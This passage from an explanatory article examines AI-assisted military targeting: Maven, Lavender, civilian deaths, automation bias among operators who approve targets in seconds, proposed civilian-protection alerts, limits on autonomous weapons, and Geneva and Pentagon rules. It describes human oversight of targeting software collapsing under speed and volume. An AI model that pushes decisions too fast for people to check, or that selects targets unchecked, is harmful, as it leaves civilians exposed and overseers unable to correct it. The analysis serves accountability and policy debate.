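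The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so they already applied during more than a third of the "before" period. It would be more informative to separate the months before March 2017, the months from March to December, and the period after Maven arrived. If strikes had already multiplied by the autumn of 2017, software that arrived in December could not have caused that rise. It would also help to compare with a country where the rules changed but Maven did not arrive.

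The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) acknowledges most of these limits. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, and the article accepts that other factors contributed, so the rise does not show that Maven caused the deaths. The figures also do not support the claim that AI made the strikes safer. Palantir told the reporters that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Airwars and The Intercept found no evidence that introducing it had reduced harm.

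Maven could in principle have contributed without mislabelling anything. One of its purposes is to find more targets and speed up attacks, and more strikes mean more mistakes even if commanders judge each strike as well as before.

### When people only click "accept"

Manson described an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". The software showed him little about why it had flagged each target. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

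Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds. Airwars reports that a targeting team at Fort Bragg had only 20 people. If 20 people split 5,000 targets equally over 12-hour shifts, each would have less than three minutes per target. In Gaza, the Lavender system picked out suspected members of Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source said he would spend 20 seconds on each suspect and add nothing but "a stamp of approval".

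Suppose the software wrongly marks 100 civilian vehicles as military targets, and a person who studies the video catches 84 of them, the same rate as the analysts' score. If he studies only a quarter of the cases and accepts the rest, he catches 21 and leaves 79 errors uncorrected, even though his judgement is no worse.

The ICRC says a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a radio link. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A supervisor who sees only a moving box labelled "tank" lacks that awareness and has no reason to ask for it. Showing him the last ten seconds of video would do more to protect a misidentified farmer than adding a second supervisor who sees the same labels.

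Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the decision to strike to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of them, said this was to keep civilians from being hit. He also said that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. His company therefore also has a military reason to keep people involved, which may disappear as recognition improves.

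Armies could learn how well their operators catch errors if they recorded when software had suggested a target. The US military apparently does not do this reliably. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior official said Maven had helped identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. When Airwars asked about his death for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him had involved it.

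His family said the missile hit a parked car a few metres from him. He may have been a bystander, so his death does not show that Maven misidentified anything. But Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Until they do, nobody can calculate whether operators reject more bad suggestions than they accept.

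Politico reported in early 2026 that the Pentagon had cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent, and the team assessing civilian casualties at Central Command from ten people to one. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) warn in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, that AI is making attacks too fast for human oversight to keep up with.

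### Alerts that would protect civilians

The same software could look for reasons not to attack. Lewis and Ilachinski of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, proposed four such uses in 2022:

- Transient civilians: the software watches the area around a target and sends an alert when more people appear.
- Changed scenes: it compares the images behind the estimate of civilian harm with the latest ones, and points out differences such as an extra vehicle beside a building.
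- Swapped vehicles: it warns that the vehicle on the screen is not the one that the operator was following earlier.
- Protected symbols: it looks for signs such as the red cross and red crescent and alerts the operator or the chain of command.

The table applies them to three civilian scenes. It assumes that each alert works as intended.

| Alert | Towed tank | Army truck full of evacuees | Herder with a rifle |
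|---|---|---|---|
| Transient civilians | Catches it if the farmer or his neighbours are visible | Catches people on the roof, but not under a canvas cover | Misses him if he is the target, but may notice his family |
| Changed scene | Catches the tractor if an earlier image shows the tank alone | Catches it if an earlier image shows the truck empty | Mostly misses him |
| Swapped vehicle | Misses it, because it is the same tank | Catches it only if the operator had been following another truck | Does not apply |
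| Protected symbol | Misses it | Catches it only if the crew displays a sign | Misses him |

The alert for changed scenes is the most promising for the towed tank, because it only has to detect that something has appeared in front of the tank and doesn't need a class for tractors. Shadows, snow and parked cars would also trigger it, so its value depends on how many false alerts operators tolerate before they start ignoring it.

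An alert about people has to come early enough for the operator to act on it. If a weapon takes 30 seconds to arrive, someone walking at 1.5 metres a second can cover 45 metres and a car at 15 metres a second can cover 450, so the software would have to watch an area much wider than the blast. According to the Pentagon's records of its air war against the Islamic State, people often entered the target area after the weapon's release. An alert at that point helps only if the operator can still divert the weapon.

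Such alerts also don't show who the people are, so observers could still mistake rescuers for fighters. The drone crew in Uruzgan explained away a report of a child, and they could have dismissed an alert too, unless the rules had required them to stop when they received one.

The alert for swapped vehicles solves a narrow problem. It could help if a suspect's car and a family's car disappear under the same bridge and only one comes out, or if a drone like Scaleout's returns to a target it has lost. It would not have helped the Ahmed family in West Mosul, because the observers had matched their car to a description and had not lost track of another car.

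Symbol recognition is closest to practical use. Lewis and Ilachinski report that the Australian military has tested it in the field. They note that a symbol does not prove that a place is protected, because someone may be misusing it. The absence of a symbol is even weaker evidence that something is unprotected, since some evacuation crews have removed theirs. A force that wanted to attack evacuation vehicles could also use the software to find them.

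Lewis and Ilachinski analysed the strike in Kabul that killed Zemari Ahmadi's family and concluded that several of their proposals might have helped to prevent it. But in 2022 they saw no armies choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

### Limits on targets, places and times

An army can also restrict where it uses the software and against which targets. The ICRC cites a SIPRI survey that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention, and 50 recognised targets but left the decision to an operator. Armies mostly used those 49 for defence, and usually switched on the autonomous mode only for limited periods. Much of their safety came from these restrictions, because the software was fairly simple.

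Restricting the target list to objects that are military by nature helps the herder most. The weapon cannot select him, whatever he is carrying, though he could still die beside a listed vehicle. The restriction does not help the evacuees unless the list also excludes army trucks, which are military by nature. A list limited to tanks, artillery and missile launchers would exclude them, but armies have an incentive to include trucks because destroying supply trucks can stop an offensive. The restriction does not help the farmer, because the tank behind him is a listed target.

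The limit also works only as well as the recogniser. If the software labels an armoured evacuation van as a personnel carrier, and carriers are on the list, the van becomes a target. Without such a limit, the list can include civilian objects, as it reportedly did for the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which had propane tanks on its list.

Using a weapon only in areas without civilians would protect civilians in all three scenes, if the areas really were empty. That is plausible at sea and in some deserts, but much less so in farmland near a front line, as the continuing police evacuations in Ukraine show. A commander who relied on an evacuation order would wrongly assume that the people who are hardest to move had left. An area that was empty in the morning could also have a farmer checking his field by the afternoon.

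A short time window reduces this last risk. Suppose that surveillance shows an area to be empty, and that civilians afterwards enter at random, on average once every 10 hours. The chance that somebody enters within t hours is:

chance = 1 − e^(−t ÷ 10)

The chance that a civilian enters the region is about 3 per cent in a 20-minute window and about 45 per cent in six hours. Sweden's ALMA demonstration lasted less than 320 seconds, so the chance would be under 1 per cent. If civilians are equally likely to enter any part of the region, an area 18 times as large has 18 times as many arrivals, and 20 minutes there carries the same risk as six hours in the smaller area.

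The formula doesn't help if the first check missed someone. A herder asleep under a tree is there from the start, so a shorter window doesn't protect him. The average can also be badly out of date after a retreat, when many farmers go out to their fields at once.

The limits therefore work much better together. A target list without trucks or people keeps the weapon from selecting the evacuees and the herder even if the area is not empty. The farmer's protection depends entirely on limits on place and time, so a weapon that targets tanks should not search farmland from which the enemy has just withdrawn. An army that follows this rule gives up some chances to destroy tanks that the enemy might recover.

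A commander can learn which limits to set on the weapon's use from tests on deliberately odd scenes. The tester could stage a tractor towing a tank, people riding on an army truck and a herder with a rifle. The tester has to record the labels the system assigns and whether the weapon then attacks, holds off or refers the decision to a person. The tester also has to test that person, by mixing the odd scenes into a queue of ordinary ones shown at the speed expected in war.

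Even a failed test is useful because it can show commanders when a weapon will make mistakes. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how it will perform in a particular situation. A weapon that attacks every towed tank is unreliable in that situation but highly predictable, so a commander who knows this can keep it away from farms. NGA has created a standard "model card" and formal evaluation criteria for its recognition models, and MeriTalk reports that the agency has accredited two models, one of them within Maven. The card would be a good place to record results for tows and evacuations.

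### What Geneva and Washington require

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 a group of government experts under the convention concluded that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target that such weapons can engage, and the duration, area and scale of their use. This conclusion is close to what the ICRC had been proposing since 2018, but it is not binding, and the words "when necessary" let each state decide whether limits are needed.

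The states met again from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide, among other things, whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The definition they were considering covers only systems that both select a target and strike it. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept concluded that software such as Maven, which identifies targets for people to attack, would fall outside that definition.

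A treaty with the narrow definition would cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia if reports that it chose its own target are right. It would not cover the attack at Barisha, because a commander ordered it, or an attack on a towed tank if an operator had clicked "accept" after three seconds. There is a practical argument for the narrow definition, since one broad enough to include Maven might also include much ordinary intelligence software, and fewer states would agree to it. The law of war applies to all these attacks, but the treaty would put no new limits on the systems with the longest record of use.

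Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, similarly covers weapon systems but not software that only recommends targets. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could lawfully send a tank-hunting drone over farmland for hours if he intended to. An order of June 2026 called for a revision of the directive, so these requirements may change.
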